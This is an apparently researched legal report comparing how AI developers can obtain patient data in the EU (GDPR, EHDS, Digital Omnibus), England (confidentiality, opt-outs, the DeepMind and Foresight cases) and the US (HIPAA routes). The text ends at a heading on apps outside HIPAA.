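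Chest X-rays without names may still be personal data for the company that holds them. Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, and it was right in about 95% of cases. Someone with one named X-ray of a patient could therefore search an unnamed collection for her other images. Whether the company has reasonable means of doing so depends partly on what other collections it holds or can buy. The written reports may also identify patients, because radiologists sometimes mention names, dates and places in them. A company that treats the images this way from the start loses little, and it avoids having to rebuild its legal case if a regulator decides that they are personal data.

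### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 included a narrower definition of personal data, which the Commission said took this judgment into account, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The member states removed that definition from their working text as early as February 2026. The same draft removed a proposed definition of scientific research, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). This second removal matters to the X-ray company because its case under Article 9 depends on its work counting as research.

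The member states settled their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. It keeps the present definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), put these rules in a new Article 29a, with a paragraph on what happens when someone passes coded data to a third party who can identify the people in it. That paragraph would be important for a company that resells a dataset.

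The position also contains a new Article 88bis on AI. In *AI* (2026), a statement from his organisation noyb, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls it "digital expropriation". He objects that it would presume companies to have an overriding legitimate interest whenever they use personal data in the context of AI, so they could train on almost anything without asking. Rudl (2026) is more restrained in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. He reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis, with a right to object, but he considers that basis shaky.

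Schrems's warning is overstated for hospital records. Article 88bis would make it easier for the Dublin company to satisfy Article 6, which was never its main difficulty, but would leave the ban in Article 9 in place. The Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9 for developing AI, but its draft covers only sensitive data that enter a training set by accident. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they find. A company that deliberately collects chest X-rays would still need consent, a research law or another existing exception. In comments included in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected that the proposed exception favours one technology in a law meant to treat all technologies alike.

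None of this is law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl, who expected the European Parliament to agree on its own position in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December 2026 that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the European People's Party. The heads of government had wanted a deal by the end of 2026. Projects planned now need to follow the GDPR as it stands.

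### The EHDS permit

Under Regulation (EU) 2025/327, the company could apply to a health data access body instead of negotiating with Lyon and Eindhoven. Each member state must set up such a body, a public authority that decides who may use health data for secondary purposes.

The project has to fit one of the purposes in Article 53. Three are open only to public bodies and those working for them: protecting public and occupational health, policymaking and regulation, and official statistics. The others, open to anyone, are education in the health and care sectors, improving the care of patients by using other patients' data, and scientific research related to health or care. Research expressly covers developing products and "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including those in medical devices and AI systems. It must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety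 of care, with the aim of benefiting people such as patients and health professionals. A lung tumour detector should easily meet this requirement, but a general chatbot that would only become slightly more fluent in medical language might not.

Article 54 prohibits some uses of the data even with a permit. A user may not base decisions that harm people on the data, such as raising their insurance premiums or rejecting them for jobs, and may not use the data for advertising or to develop harmful products such as cigarettes.

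The company files a single application for both countries, but the access body in each country decides on the data held there, so France could agree while the Netherlands refuses. The company must describe the data it wants and how it will use them. If it asks for coded images, it must explain why anonymised ones would not be enough. A company that needs to link a patient's X-ray to the diagnosis she received two years later should be able to explain this.

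An access body has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more. The hospital then has three months to deliver the data, which the body can extend by another three in justified cases, and the body has two more months to make the data available. The company could therefore wait eight months, or fourteen with both extensions. It also pays fees. It then works in a secure processing environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data, so someone will have to decide whether the trained model itself contains any.

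#### What the permit does to the legal grounds

The regulation obliges the hospital to supply the data, so the hospital no longer has to justify doing so by citing a public task or weighing interests. The company still needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, normally legitimate interest, and has to set it out in the application. The regulation also serves as the EU law that the research exception in Article 9 requires.

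The regulation also takes away most of the power that Article 9(4) of the GDPR gives to member states. A state can no longer add its own conditions, such as requiring consent, for data supplied under the regulation. It may keep stricter measures only for genetic and other molecular data, data from wellness apps, and biobanks. X-rays are not included in these exceptions. Dutch law would have required the Eindhoven hospital to ask a Dutch patient before supplying her X-ray, but from 2029 she will have to opt out to keep it out of the company's dataset.

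The regulation does not change contracts between hospitals and companies, so a company will be able to compare getting a permit with signing a contract with a hospital. In the Netherlands, a permit may save it from having to ask thousands of patients for consent. In France, where it does not need their consent anyway, a contract with one willing hospital could well be quicker.

#### When each part applies

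| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The regulation is in force, but most of its duties have not begun |
| 26 March 2027 | General date of application; member states and the Commission must have the main preparations in place |
| 26 March 2029 | Permits, the duty to supply most kinds of data, and the opt-out from secondary use |
| 26 March 2031 | Duty to supply genetic and other molecular data, clinical trial data, research cohorts, and data on factors such as income and environment |
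| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU and international organisations can apply to join the cross-border network |

A company can apply to train AI on X-rays from March 2029, but a doctor in another hospital gains the right to open the same images through the regulation's services only in March 2031.

### The Article 71 opt-out

Patients can use the Article 71 opt-out at any time and can later opt back in. The opt-out applies to every hospital, insurer and registry in the country that has to supply data, so patients do not need to contact each one. Member states may also let patients opt out more narrowly, for instance from one type of use.

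Official information is sometimes wrong about this. The digital agency of Portugal's health service, SPMS (2025), tells the public in a flyer that their data may "with their consent" help to advance the understanding of diseases. The scheme does not work by opt-in, as Misek and colleagues state in their guideline. A Portuguese patient who believed the flyer could reasonably wait to be asked for consent and never be asked.

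The opt-out does not cover anonymised data, because they are no longer personal data and because nobody can remove a patient's X-ray without knowing which one it is. Under the regulation, the same practical limit holds for coded data. A refusal applies where the patient can be identified in the dataset, and a data holder with no other need to identify patients does not have to do so just to carry out the opt-out.

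Whether a refusal takes effect therefore depends on when the images are anonymised. If the Lyon hospital anonymised its X-rays years ago for a teaching collection, a refusal in 2029 comes too late for those copies. If the access body receives named or coded X-rays and anonymises them for the company, it first has to handle personal data under the permit, and the better reading is that it must remove the patient's images before it starts. Otherwise a state could make the right to refuse largely ineffective by anonymising all data on arrival.

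#### When a state may override a refusal

A member state can pass a law that allows access to data that patients have refused to share, but only if all of the following conditions are met. The applicant must be a public body with a public health mandate, or an organisation that performs public tasks in that field or works for a public authority. It must need the data for public health, policymaking, official statistics, or research that serves important reasons of public interest. It must be unable to get the data in time by other means under equivalent conditions. The law must include specific safeguards for patients' rights.

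The Dublin company could not use such a law to fill gaps in its training set. This might change if a health ministry commissioned the tumour detector for a national screening programme. The ministry would then have to show that the X-rays of people who had not refused were not enough. That would be hard if only a few percent had refused, but easier for a rare disease, where losing even a few cases matters.

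#### Why a refusal stops at the border

The right to opt out exists throughout the EU, but each state builds its own system for recording refusals. Misek and colleagues explain that a refusal applies to data held in the country that provided the care. If a woman from Eindhoven opts out at home and then breaks a rib skiing in the Alps, the hospital in Lyon that X-rays her chest will have no record of her Dutch refusal, and her image can enter the company's dataset from France. She would have to opt out in France as well to prevent this, perhaps through a website that requires a French identity number.

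Limiting an opt-out to one country's data is a serious defect in a scheme meant to move data across borders. A patient who opts out in the Netherlands could easily believe that her refusal applies across the EU. BBMRI-ERIC's *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025), a set of recommendations from patient advocates working with Europe's biobank network, calls for harmonised national systems. The guideline leaves closer alignment to later EU rules. Until those rules exist, states should at least tell people on the opt-out page which country's data their refusal covers.

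### How the opt-out entered the regulation

The Commission's original proposal of May 2022 gave patients no way to refuse secondary use. Even where national law required consent, the access body was to supply the data without it, using the new regulation as its legal basis. The Commission deliberately left out an opt-out because it saw the differences between national consent rules as one of the main obstacles to cross-border research, and an opt-out risked bringing back some of those differences. Permits, coded data and closed computer systems were meant to protect patients instead.

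Drug companies and other health organisations liked the proposal as it was. When legislators began to consider an opt-out, these groups warned of "scientific damage" and a barrier to research, according to Citeline's *EU Health Data Access Proposal Should Not Include Opt-Out Model, Pharma Says*. Their concern about gaps in the data was valid, but they also had an interest in getting data cheaply.

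In its position of December 2023, the European Parliament demanded an opt-out for most data and explicit permission for some of the most sensitive data, such as genetic data. The member states, in their position that month, preferred to let each country decide whether to offer an opt-out. Some governments pushed for more protection in the final talks. Austria's social affairs ministry said in a statement quoted in Gesund.at's *EU* (2024) that the country had sought the highest data protection standards from the beginning.

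In the March 2024 compromise, Parliament secured an opt-out in every country but gave up its requirement of prior permission for sensitive data. Member states gained the right to override refusals for public purposes and to set stricter rules for genetic data.

The drug manufacturers' federation EFPIA then warned that the opt-out could be "extremely burdensome" for companies that run clinical trials, according to Citeline's *Pharma Industry Stresses Importance Of Getting EU Health Data Opt-Out Right*. Trial sponsors usually hold coded data and do not know their participants' names, so they could not match a list of refusals against their files. The rule that a data holder need not identify people just to apply the opt-out resolves much of this complaint, but it also means that refusals do not cover those files.

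### Germany, Finland, France and the Netherlands

The four countries start from such different laws that the same regulation will loosen the rules for some patients and tighten them for others.

Germany has already moved away from consent, but not in a way that helps the Dublin company much. Its Health Data Use Act, in force since March 2024, lets a hospital use its own patients' records for research without asking them. The hospital generally may not pass those records to an outside company on that basis. The company could try to work with a German hospital that trains the model itself, or seek patients' consent. The national research data centre for health, which began taking applications in October 2025, accepts companies, and the law permits the use of its data to train AI. But the centre holds insurance claims, covering about 75 million people, which show that a patient had an X-ray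 but not what it showed. Data from the electronic patient record are due to be added unless the patient objects. German law gives people no comparable right to keep their claims data out of the centre, but Article 71 will require one for secondary use under the EHDS.

Finland has the system most like the EHDS. Under a 2019 act, a single authority, Findata, grants permits for health and social data from many registers and provides a closed environment for analysing them. Patients are not asked for consent, and those who disagree must use the GDPR's right to object. The act treats companies more strictly than the EHDS will. It allows only aggregated statistics for development and innovation. These are useless for training an image model, so a company that needs individual X-rays must qualify as a scientific researcher. Finland already has the infrastructure, so its main tasks are to add an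 opt-out that requires no reasons and to widen access for product development.

The change for patients will probably be smallest in France, because patients there already have a right to object to research on their records. They do not yet have a single refusal that works everywhere, so they may have to object to one hospital or one project at a time, after noticing the information about it. France can also build on the Health Data Hub, which has received applications for health data since 2019 and has a committee that examines whether projects serve the public interest.

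The Netherlands has the most left to do. Its health ministry is preparing an access body through the HDAB-NL programme, but the harder part will be explaining to patients why a company can obtain records that their own hospital could not have given it without asking them. Dutch patients are used to a law that generally requires their consent. If they first hear of the new rule from a newspaper story about a company training AI on their X-rays, many may opt out in anger, including people who would have agreed if the hospital had asked.

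## Obtaining data for AI training in England

Suppose the Dublin company also asks an NHS hospital in Leeds for chest X-rays. The EHDS will not apply, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. The project must comply with both the UK GDPR, the British version of the GDPR, and the hospital's common law duty of confidentiality to its patients. The common law is the set of rules that English judges have built up case by case.

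### Data protection and confidentiality

Data protection law is probably the easier test for the company to meet. Under Article 6, the company can claim a legitimate interest and the hospital can rely on its public task. For Article 9, the Data Protection Act 2018 contains a general condition for research in the public interest, so the company does not have to find a special research statute, as it did in France and the Netherlands. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that research can be scientific even if a company does it for profit.

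The duty of confidentiality is harder to satisfy, because the hospital may pass on what it learned from a patient in confidence only if she consents, a statute allows it, or the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. Doctors rely on the public interest in cases such as a patient who is a danger to others, and it is unlikely to justify disclosing 100,000 X-rays for a commercial product. A company that cannot ask the patients for consent therefore needs either a statute or data that are no longer confidential. The Court of Appeal allowed the second option in 1999, in a case brought by the company Source Informatics. It held that pharmacists could sell prescription data from which nobody could identify the patients.

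NHS Digital, the national data body that merged into NHS England in 2023, treated pseudonymised data as meeting the regulator's code on anonymisation if the recipient had signed its contract and data sharing agreement. Under this approach, a pseudonymised X-ray can be personal data under the UK GDPR and still fall outside the duty of confidentiality. Much of the debate in England about AI training is over whether this is acceptable.

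### The regulations of 2002

Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows the Health Secretary to set the duty of confidentiality aside for medical purposes. The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002 set out the rules for doing so. Regulation 3 covers communicable diseases and other risks to public health, and the government relied on it during the Covid-19 pandemic. Regulation 5 covers medical research more generally, but each project needs approval from the Health Research Authority, which first takes advice from an independent panel, the Confidentiality Advisory Group.

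To get approval, the company would have to show that it could not reasonably ask for consent or use data that do not identify anyone. The panel can also attach conditions. The Confidentiality Advisory Group's *March 2025 Sub Committee CAG minutes* (2025) record that the panel made its support for a cancer research resource in Oxford conditional on seeing the communication plan and draft notices before any confidential data moved. The panel also wanted those notices to give the project's own opt-out more prominence than the national one.

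With approval, the Leeds hospital can supply the X-rays without breaching confidence. The approval does not change the company's obligations under the UK GDPR, because section 251 forbids regulations that conflict with data protection law.

### What each opt-out stops

Patients in England have two ways to refuse secondary use, and neither covers everything that its name suggests.

The government introduced the National Data Opt-Out in May 2018. It applies to confidential patient information, which both identifies a patient and reveals something about their health or care. Patients can opt out in the NHS App or by phone, email or post. According to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*, their choice stays on the system unless they change it, even after they die. The opt-out mainly affects projects with section 251 approval, where the panel normally requires data holders to respect it.

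The national data opt-out does not apply to data that the NHS regards as anonymised, which includes most pseudonymised releases. Nor does it apply to a study that the patient has explicitly agreed to join, whether she agreed before or after opting out. NHS Digital's *What the national data opt-out means for researchers* says that most researchers "will see no impact", because they do not rely on section 251. A patient who opted out to keep her record out of research might be dismayed to read this.

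The national opt-out also does not cover the national register of cancers, rare diseases and congenital anomalies, which has a separate opt-out. NHS's *Make your choice about sharing data from your health records* tells patients that their refusal does not apply to the Federated Data Platform, software that connects data across NHS organisations, because it processes data for their direct care. OpenSAFELY, a research platform that analyses GP records without handing them over, is also exempt, according to its *National Data Opt-Outs*, although an individual project may choose to apply the opt-out.

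A patient can register a Type 1 opt-out with her general practice to stop it from sharing her identifiable GP record for purposes other than her own care. Because the practice does not send the record for those purposes, nobody who would have received it can make a coded copy. But the opt-out covers only the GP record, so a hospital can still supply her X-rays, and it does not recall data that the practice sent before she opted out.

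| Use of the data | National Data Opt-Out | Type 1 opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own care | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Identifiable hospital records, for research approved under section 251 | Normally stops the use | Does not apply |
| Identifiable GP records, for research approved under section 251 | Normally stops the use | Keeps the record in the practice |
| Pseudonymised hospital records | Normally does not apply | Does not apply |
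| GP records collected nationally for Covid-19 research | Not applied | Kept the record out if the patient had already refused |

Whether a patient's opt-out applies to the Leeds X-rays may depend on who removes the names, even though the company receives much the same X-rays either way. If hospital staff replace the names with codes before they send anything, the NHS will probably treat the images as de-identified, and the National Data Opt-Out will not apply. If the company's staff extract the images from named files at the hospital, the project needs section 251 approval, and the hospital must normally leave out everyone who has opted out.

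A patient still has the right to object under the UK GDPR. The UK Health Security Agency, in *Approval standards and guidelines* (2025), expects organisations to provide for this right separately, because complying with the National Data Opt-Out does not fulfil it. But the patient has to know which organisation to write to and about which project.

### Royal Free and Google DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS hospital trust in London, gave Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test an app that warns doctors about acute kidney injury. The trust argued that the testing was direct care, for which it could rely on implied consent. But many of the patients had no kidney trouble and were not being treated with the app, so they had little reason to expect a technology company to hold their records.

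In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, found that the arrangement "failed to comply with data protection law", as The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data* reported. By then the two sides had replaced their agreement. The ICO had the trust commit to establishing a proper legal basis, assessing the effect on privacy and commissioning an audit.

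The more lasting change is that NHS policy now favours secure data environments (the English name for secure processing environments) over handing out copies of records, which is how DeepMind received them. This deals well with the fear that a company will take the records away, but it does not settle whether anyone was entitled to use them for the project. The Royal Free's mistake was about that entitlement, which became the issue again in 2025.

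### Foresight

Foresight is a generative model that reads a patient's past medical events, such as diagnoses, admissions and vaccinations, and predicts the next one. According to Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, researchers at University College London and King's College London built it on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They trained it in NHS England's secure data environment. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the training data as more than 10 billion events from about 57 million people, covering November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

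The researchers wanted data on almost everyone so that the model would also work for people with rare diseases and for small minorities. They hoped to identify high-risk groups early enough to intervene, according to *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the May 2025 announcement from the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH. They gave heart attacks and new diagnoses as examples of what the model might predict.

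Some of the data came from GP records that NHS Digital began collecting nationally during the pandemic, for Covid-19 purposes only. The collection excluded patients who had registered a Type 1 opt-out, but not those who had registered only a National Data Opt-Out. Patients with a Type 1 opt-out could presumably still be in the training data through their hospital admissions and vaccinations.

#### The doctors' complaint and the pause

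The joint IT committee of the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) learned of the project late. David Wrigley of the BMA told Pulse that GPs "were not aware" that anyone was using the Covid-19 data to train an AI model. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed the project.

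RCGP (2025) said that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data "beyond what they've given permission for". This slightly misdescribes the problem, because patients had not given permission for the Covid-19 research either. The government had required practices to supply the records. However, the collection had a legal limit, and doctors had supplied the data on the understanding that this limit would be respected.

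#### Was it Covid-19 research?

Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that NHS England defended Foresight by saying it was covered by an existing agreement with a consortium of researchers, which a group representing the GP profession had reviewed. Only approved researchers could work on the data, and NHS staff checked any results before they left the environment.

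The review came too early to cover Foresight. In *Medical Records*, a written answer to the House of Lords, health minister Merron (2025) dates the GP group's advice to June 2020 and July 2021. Work on Foresight began in 2023. The agreement let the consortium's own oversight committee, which included an NHS representative, approve individual projects. Merron confirmed that NHS England's independent advisers had not reviewed the projects individually. The GP profession had therefore accepted a programme of research into Covid-19 and heart disease, and the oversight committee later decided that the programme could include a generative model.

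There was an argument that Foresight counted as Covid-19 research. The project's formal title referred to patient histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", and the researchers said its use was restricted to Covid-related research. The pandemic changed how people fell ill and when they got care, so a model of medical histories from those years could help explain its effects. But the public case for Foresight was about preventing illness in general, and NHS England listed uses beyond Covid-19 among the team's future aims.

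NHS England's Advisory Group for Data soon had to make the same judgement about other projects. Its minutes of 5 June, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), record that NHS England had stopped new projects under the agreement and would bring the last ones to the group. A week later, according to minutes also titled *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the group considered eight of them and supported four. It turned down the others mostly because Covid-19 was not central enough or the purpose was too broad. One rejected project would have simulated how the health service detects and manages disease of the aorta, with Covid-19 added to a wider study.

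Foresight was not among the eight, and it is hard to say whether the group would have accepted it. A general model of everyone's health looks more like the rejected projects. But the group accepted a study that planned to improve risk prediction for stroke and dementia, provided that it concentrated on the pandemic, so a narrower version of Foresight might well have been accepted too.

#### The complaint to the regulator

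On 6 July 2025 medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner's Office about Foresight. The complaint, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), argues that approval for a Covid-19 project in 2020 could not cover training a general AI model from 2023. It also objects that NHS England's public register of data uses did not list Foresight, so patients had no reliable way to find out about it.

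The campaigners also reject the claim that the researchers had removed all personal information. They point out that if a woman has given birth three times, the dates of those births are almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who recognised them could read the rest of her linked history. This is a sound objection to one minister's description of the data as anonymous, but it is a weaker reason to expect harm, because only approved researchers could see the records and medConfidential itself accepts that the model remained locked inside the NHS environment.

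The complaint says that the advisers refused to support a majority of the consortium's pending projects, but the minutes show an even split. Support for only half was still a poor result for projects that the consortium was ready to start, and it supports the view that the consortium's committee had read "Covid-19 purposes" too broadly. The complaint concedes that the researchers could have built Foresight safely under the agreed procedures.

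The ICO does not appear to have published a ruling. Its disclosure log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows only that someone requested its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight and that the ICO withheld part of the information.

Foresight seems to have remained on hold since then. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the team has not submitted the project for approval, and the report of the investigation does not seem to be public. The team has released a preprint, but medConfidential says it contains no results from the secure environment, because the researchers had not asked NHS staff to check any before the pause. If so, outsiders cannot yet tell how well the model predicts or weigh the promised benefits against the objections.

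### A lawful source and an approved purpose

The Foresight researchers' data had been collected lawfully, and they had a signed agreement and a secure environment. This explained how they had obtained the records, but did not settle whether they could use them to train this model. The Royal Free had made a similar error ten years earlier, when it assumed that its right to hold records for treatment also allowed it to let DeepMind test software on them.

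A company or university offered NHS data should check the source and the purpose separately. For the source, it needs to know which law allowed the collection, what limits came with it and which opt-outs the data holder applied. For the purpose, it should ask for the decision that approved its own project and check that the approvers knew the project would train a model and what the model was for. An approval is a warning sign if it predates the project or covers a whole programme without naming the projects in it.

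The limit on how data may be used can also apply to models trained on it. In its advice on the eight projects, the Advisory Group for Data asked those responsible to find out what would happen to any models after the research ended, and whether anyone would use them commercially. A team allowed to use GP records only for Covid-19 research should not assume that it can later use a model trained on them to plan cancer services.

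A data holder that wants to allow wider uses can change the limit openly. NHS England did this with OpenSAFELY, which also began as a Covid-19 service. Pulse reported that in 2025 NHS England approved the platform's expansion to other research and wrote to practices about it. GPs may still dislike the change, but NHS England told them directly rather than leaving them to learn of it from a press release.

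### The Health Data Research Service

The government announced the Health Data Research Service in April 2025, with the Wellcome Trust as a partner and up to £600 million in funding. It is meant to give researchers a single way to apply for health data that various NHS bodies now release separately. It is separate from Health Data Research UK, whose heart data centre organised the Foresight consortium. According to the announcement of Foresight, the new service was expected to make projects like it "much easier to support".

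It is not yet clear which opt-outs the service will respect. In *HDRS could be good* (March 2026), the campaign group medConfidential asked for a National Data Opt-Out that actually takes people out of research and planning, and wrote of the service's rules, "who knows what the decisions will be". If the present policy continues, the National Data Opt-Out will have little effect on a service that offers mainly pseudonymised data in secure environments. A patient's hospital records could then be used to train a model even if the NHS App confirmed that she had opted out.

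The Type 1 opt-out could keep a patient's GP record out of the research service if the service gets its data from GP practices. The opt-out would be less useful if the data came from another NHS system that had already obtained them for her care, such as the planned single patient record. A patient who wants to keep her GP notes out of AI training would therefore need a guarantee in the research service's rules.

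Ministers could extend the National Data Opt-Out to pseudonymised data, which would leave some gaps in the datasets. Or they could keep the exemption and tell patients plainly that opting out will not stop this kind of research. The second choice would be easier to defend if ministers announced it before any company trained a model through the service.

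## Obtaining data for AI training in the United States

The Dublin company also approaches a hospital group in Ohio that holds one million chest scans with the radiologists' reports. The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, so the company does not need a legal basis simply to hold data about people. The main question is whether the hospital group may release the scans, which depends largely on HIPAA's Privacy Rule. The rule binds healthcare providers, health plans, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and their "business associates" (contractors that handle patient data for them). It protects health information that can identify a patient.

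The rule's provisions on de-identification and research do not mention AI, so a developer has to use one of five general routes. The table lists them from least to most patient involvement.

| Route | What the developer can use | Who decides | Can the patient find out? | Can the hospital sell the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified data | Records without identifiers | The hospital, or a contractor whose agreement allows it | No | Yes |
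| Health care operations | Identifiable records, to run and improve the hospital | The hospital | Only in general terms, from its privacy notice | No |
| Limited data set | Records with dates and zip codes but no names | The hospital, by agreement with the recipient | No | No; it can charge a fee that covers its costs |
| Research waiver | The identifiable records that a project needs | A review board, then the hospital | Yes, if she asks for a list of disclosures | No; it can charge a fee that covers its costs |
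| Signed authorization | Whatever the form describes | The patient | Yes | Yes, if the form says that the hospital will be paid |

### De-identified data

Once a hospital has de-identified its records by an approved method, HIPAA no longer restricts them. The hospital can give them to anyone for any purpose, and HIPAA doesn't require it to tell patients or let them opt out. HIPAA's security requirements no longer apply either, according to *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified*, a note for cloud companies from the federal health department (HHS).

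The current text of the rule, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, allows two methods. The first, often called Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, though the first three digits of a zip code can stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
- all parts of dates except the year, and exact ages over 89;
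- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses;
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints, and full-face photographs or comparable images;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also remove these details about the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It fails the test if it actually knows that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

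Removing the identifiers from a million scans takes some work. An image file usually has a header with the patient's name, date of birth and record number, and older scans may have the name printed on the picture. The reports need checking too. A careful hospital would also treat a head scan as comparable to a full-face photograph.

The second method is expert determination. Someone with statistical expertise must conclude that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", given the other information the recipient could reasonably obtain. The expert must also document the analysis. The expert can keep exact dates if the rest of the data is safe enough. But a conclusion about the Dublin company might not apply to a data broker that already has files on most American adults.

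Expert determination does not require the expert to have a particular degree or certificate, according to *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*, JD Supra's summary of official guidance. The rule also does not require the expert to be independent of the hospital. The guidance acknowledges that both expert determination and the other method, Safe Harbor, leave some risk of identification. Safe Harbor is easier for an outsider to check, but it removes dates that researchers often need and does not remove rare combinations of diagnoses that could identify a patient. Expert determination suits complex data better, provided that the hospital picks an expert who is willing to refuse approval.

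Under either method, the hospital can attach a code that lets it trace a record back to the patient. The hospital must not derive the code from information about the patient or tell the recipient how to reverse it.

#### How a contractor gains the right to reuse records

Many companies that want training data already have it, because they store a hospital's scans, run its record software or transcribe its consultations. As business associates, they can use the records only as their agreement with the hospital allows. De-identifying records counts as a use, so the agreement must allow that too. HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it* explains that once a company has de-identified records with permission, it can use them for any purpose that other laws allow.

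A single sentence in a software contract can therefore give a vendor a permanent supply of training data. Patients do not hear about the clause, and hospital managers may miss it while negotiating price and support. A hospital can strike out the clause, limit the permission to improving the product it is buying, or forbid resale. Any such limit has to be in the contract, because HIPAA will not impose one afterwards.

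### Is building a commercial model part of running a hospital?

A hospital can use identifiable records for its "health care operations" without asking patients. eCFR's *Definitions* lists quality improvement, business planning and the creation of de-identified data among these operations. It also lists training programmes, but this refers to teaching students and staff, not training AI.

A model that warns the Ohio group's nurses when a patient is deteriorating clearly fits the definition, because the hospital is trying to improve its own care. The hospital can also hire a contractor to build the model. The dispute is over whether the contractor may use the same records for a product it will sell elsewhere.

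The contractor could argue that the hospital also uses the product and benefits when it improves. It could also point out that the rule allows contractors to combine records from several hospitals for analyses that relate to those hospitals' operations, which is called data aggregation. An agreement may also let a contractor use patient information for its own management and administration, under a provision reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. A company could argue that improving its software is part of managing its business.

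These arguments probably fail for a tumour detector meant for the general market. Operations are activities "of the covered entity", here the hospital, and selling software to hospitals in other states is the company's activity. Data aggregation has to serve the hospitals that contributed the records. Management and administration more naturally means tasks such as keeping accounts and meeting legal duties than developing products. The definition of operations also excludes quality studies whose primary purpose is "generalizable knowledge", which is how the rule defines research. Developing a detector that has to work on patients everywhere comes close to that purpose.

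A harder case is transcription software that keeps getting a drug's name wrong. The hospital wants the vendor to fix the error, and the vendor may need real recordings to do so, but the correction then reaches every other customer too. A sensible test is whether the hospital would have wanted the work done even if the vendor had no other customers. Fixing the drug name would pass this test, but collecting recordings to build a new product would not.

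The dispute matters more for recordings of consultations than for chest scans. A contractor whose contract permits it can de-identify the scans and avoid the dispute. Recordings are much harder to de-identify, because voice prints are on HIPAA's list of identifiers and patients mention relatives, employers and towns as they talk.

### Limited data sets, waivers and authorization

A **limited data set** leaves out names, street addresses, contact details, record numbers and similar identifiers, but it can keep full dates, towns and zip codes. It remains protected information. A hospital can release it only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must sign a data use agreement. The recipient promises to protect the data, report any misuse, hold its subcontractors to the same terms, and not identify or contact anyone in the data.

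A limited data set, shared under a data use agreement, suits a company that needs exact dates, for example to match each scan to a biopsy three weeks later. HIPAA does not require a review board to approve the sharing, although federally funded research has separate rules. The agreement protects patients more than HIPAA does once their data are de-identified, because its terms continue to bind the recipient.

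A **research waiver** allows the release of records that still carry names. An institutional review board, which examines the ethics of research, or a similar privacy board must approve the waiver. HHS sets three criteria. The project must pose no more than a minimal risk to privacy, with plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible. The research must also be impracticable without the waiver, and impracticable without the identifiable information.

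The Dublin company would probably fail the last criterion. It does not need to know who the patients are, so a board should ask why it cannot use de-identified lung scans. A waiver makes more sense for a team that must link scans to a state's death records by name before it removes the names.

A waiver is also the only one of these routes that leaves a record a patient can request if she never signed anything. She can ask the hospital for a list of certain disclosures from the past six years. If a project involved at least 50 records, the hospital can instead list every study that may have received hers, with the researchers' contact details. The list leaves out limited data sets and de-identified data. A patient could therefore get an honest and complete answer under the rule and still not learn that a company trained a model on her scan.

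Researchers do not need a waiver in two narrower cases. They can look through records on site to plan a study if they take no patient information away. They can also study the records of people who have died, after assuring the hospital that they need the records and will use them only for that research.

A patient can permit the disclosure through a **signed authorization**. For research, the authorization can last until the study ends or have no end date, and the hospital can combine it with consent to take part in the study. A hospital is unlikely to collect a million signatures for old scans, but it can ask new patients to sign. Authorization is also the natural choice for recordings, which inherently identify people.

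#### What counts as a sale

A 2013 HIPAA rule, *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (Federal Register), prohibits the sale of identifiable patient information without each patient's authorization. A deal can count as a sale even if the hospital keeps ownership of the data, and the law firm Dickinson Wright notes that this includes leases, licences and access agreements. For research, the hospital can charge a reasonable fee for preparing and sending the data, including labour and materials.

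J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* defines payment to include indirect payment as well. A company might offer free use of the finished model, a discount on other software or shares in the business. Any of these could make the release of a limited data set an unlawful sale. HIPAA does not prohibit any of them if the data are de-identified, so a hospital that wants to earn money from its records has a strong reason to de-identify them.

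### Apps and chatbots outside HIPAA

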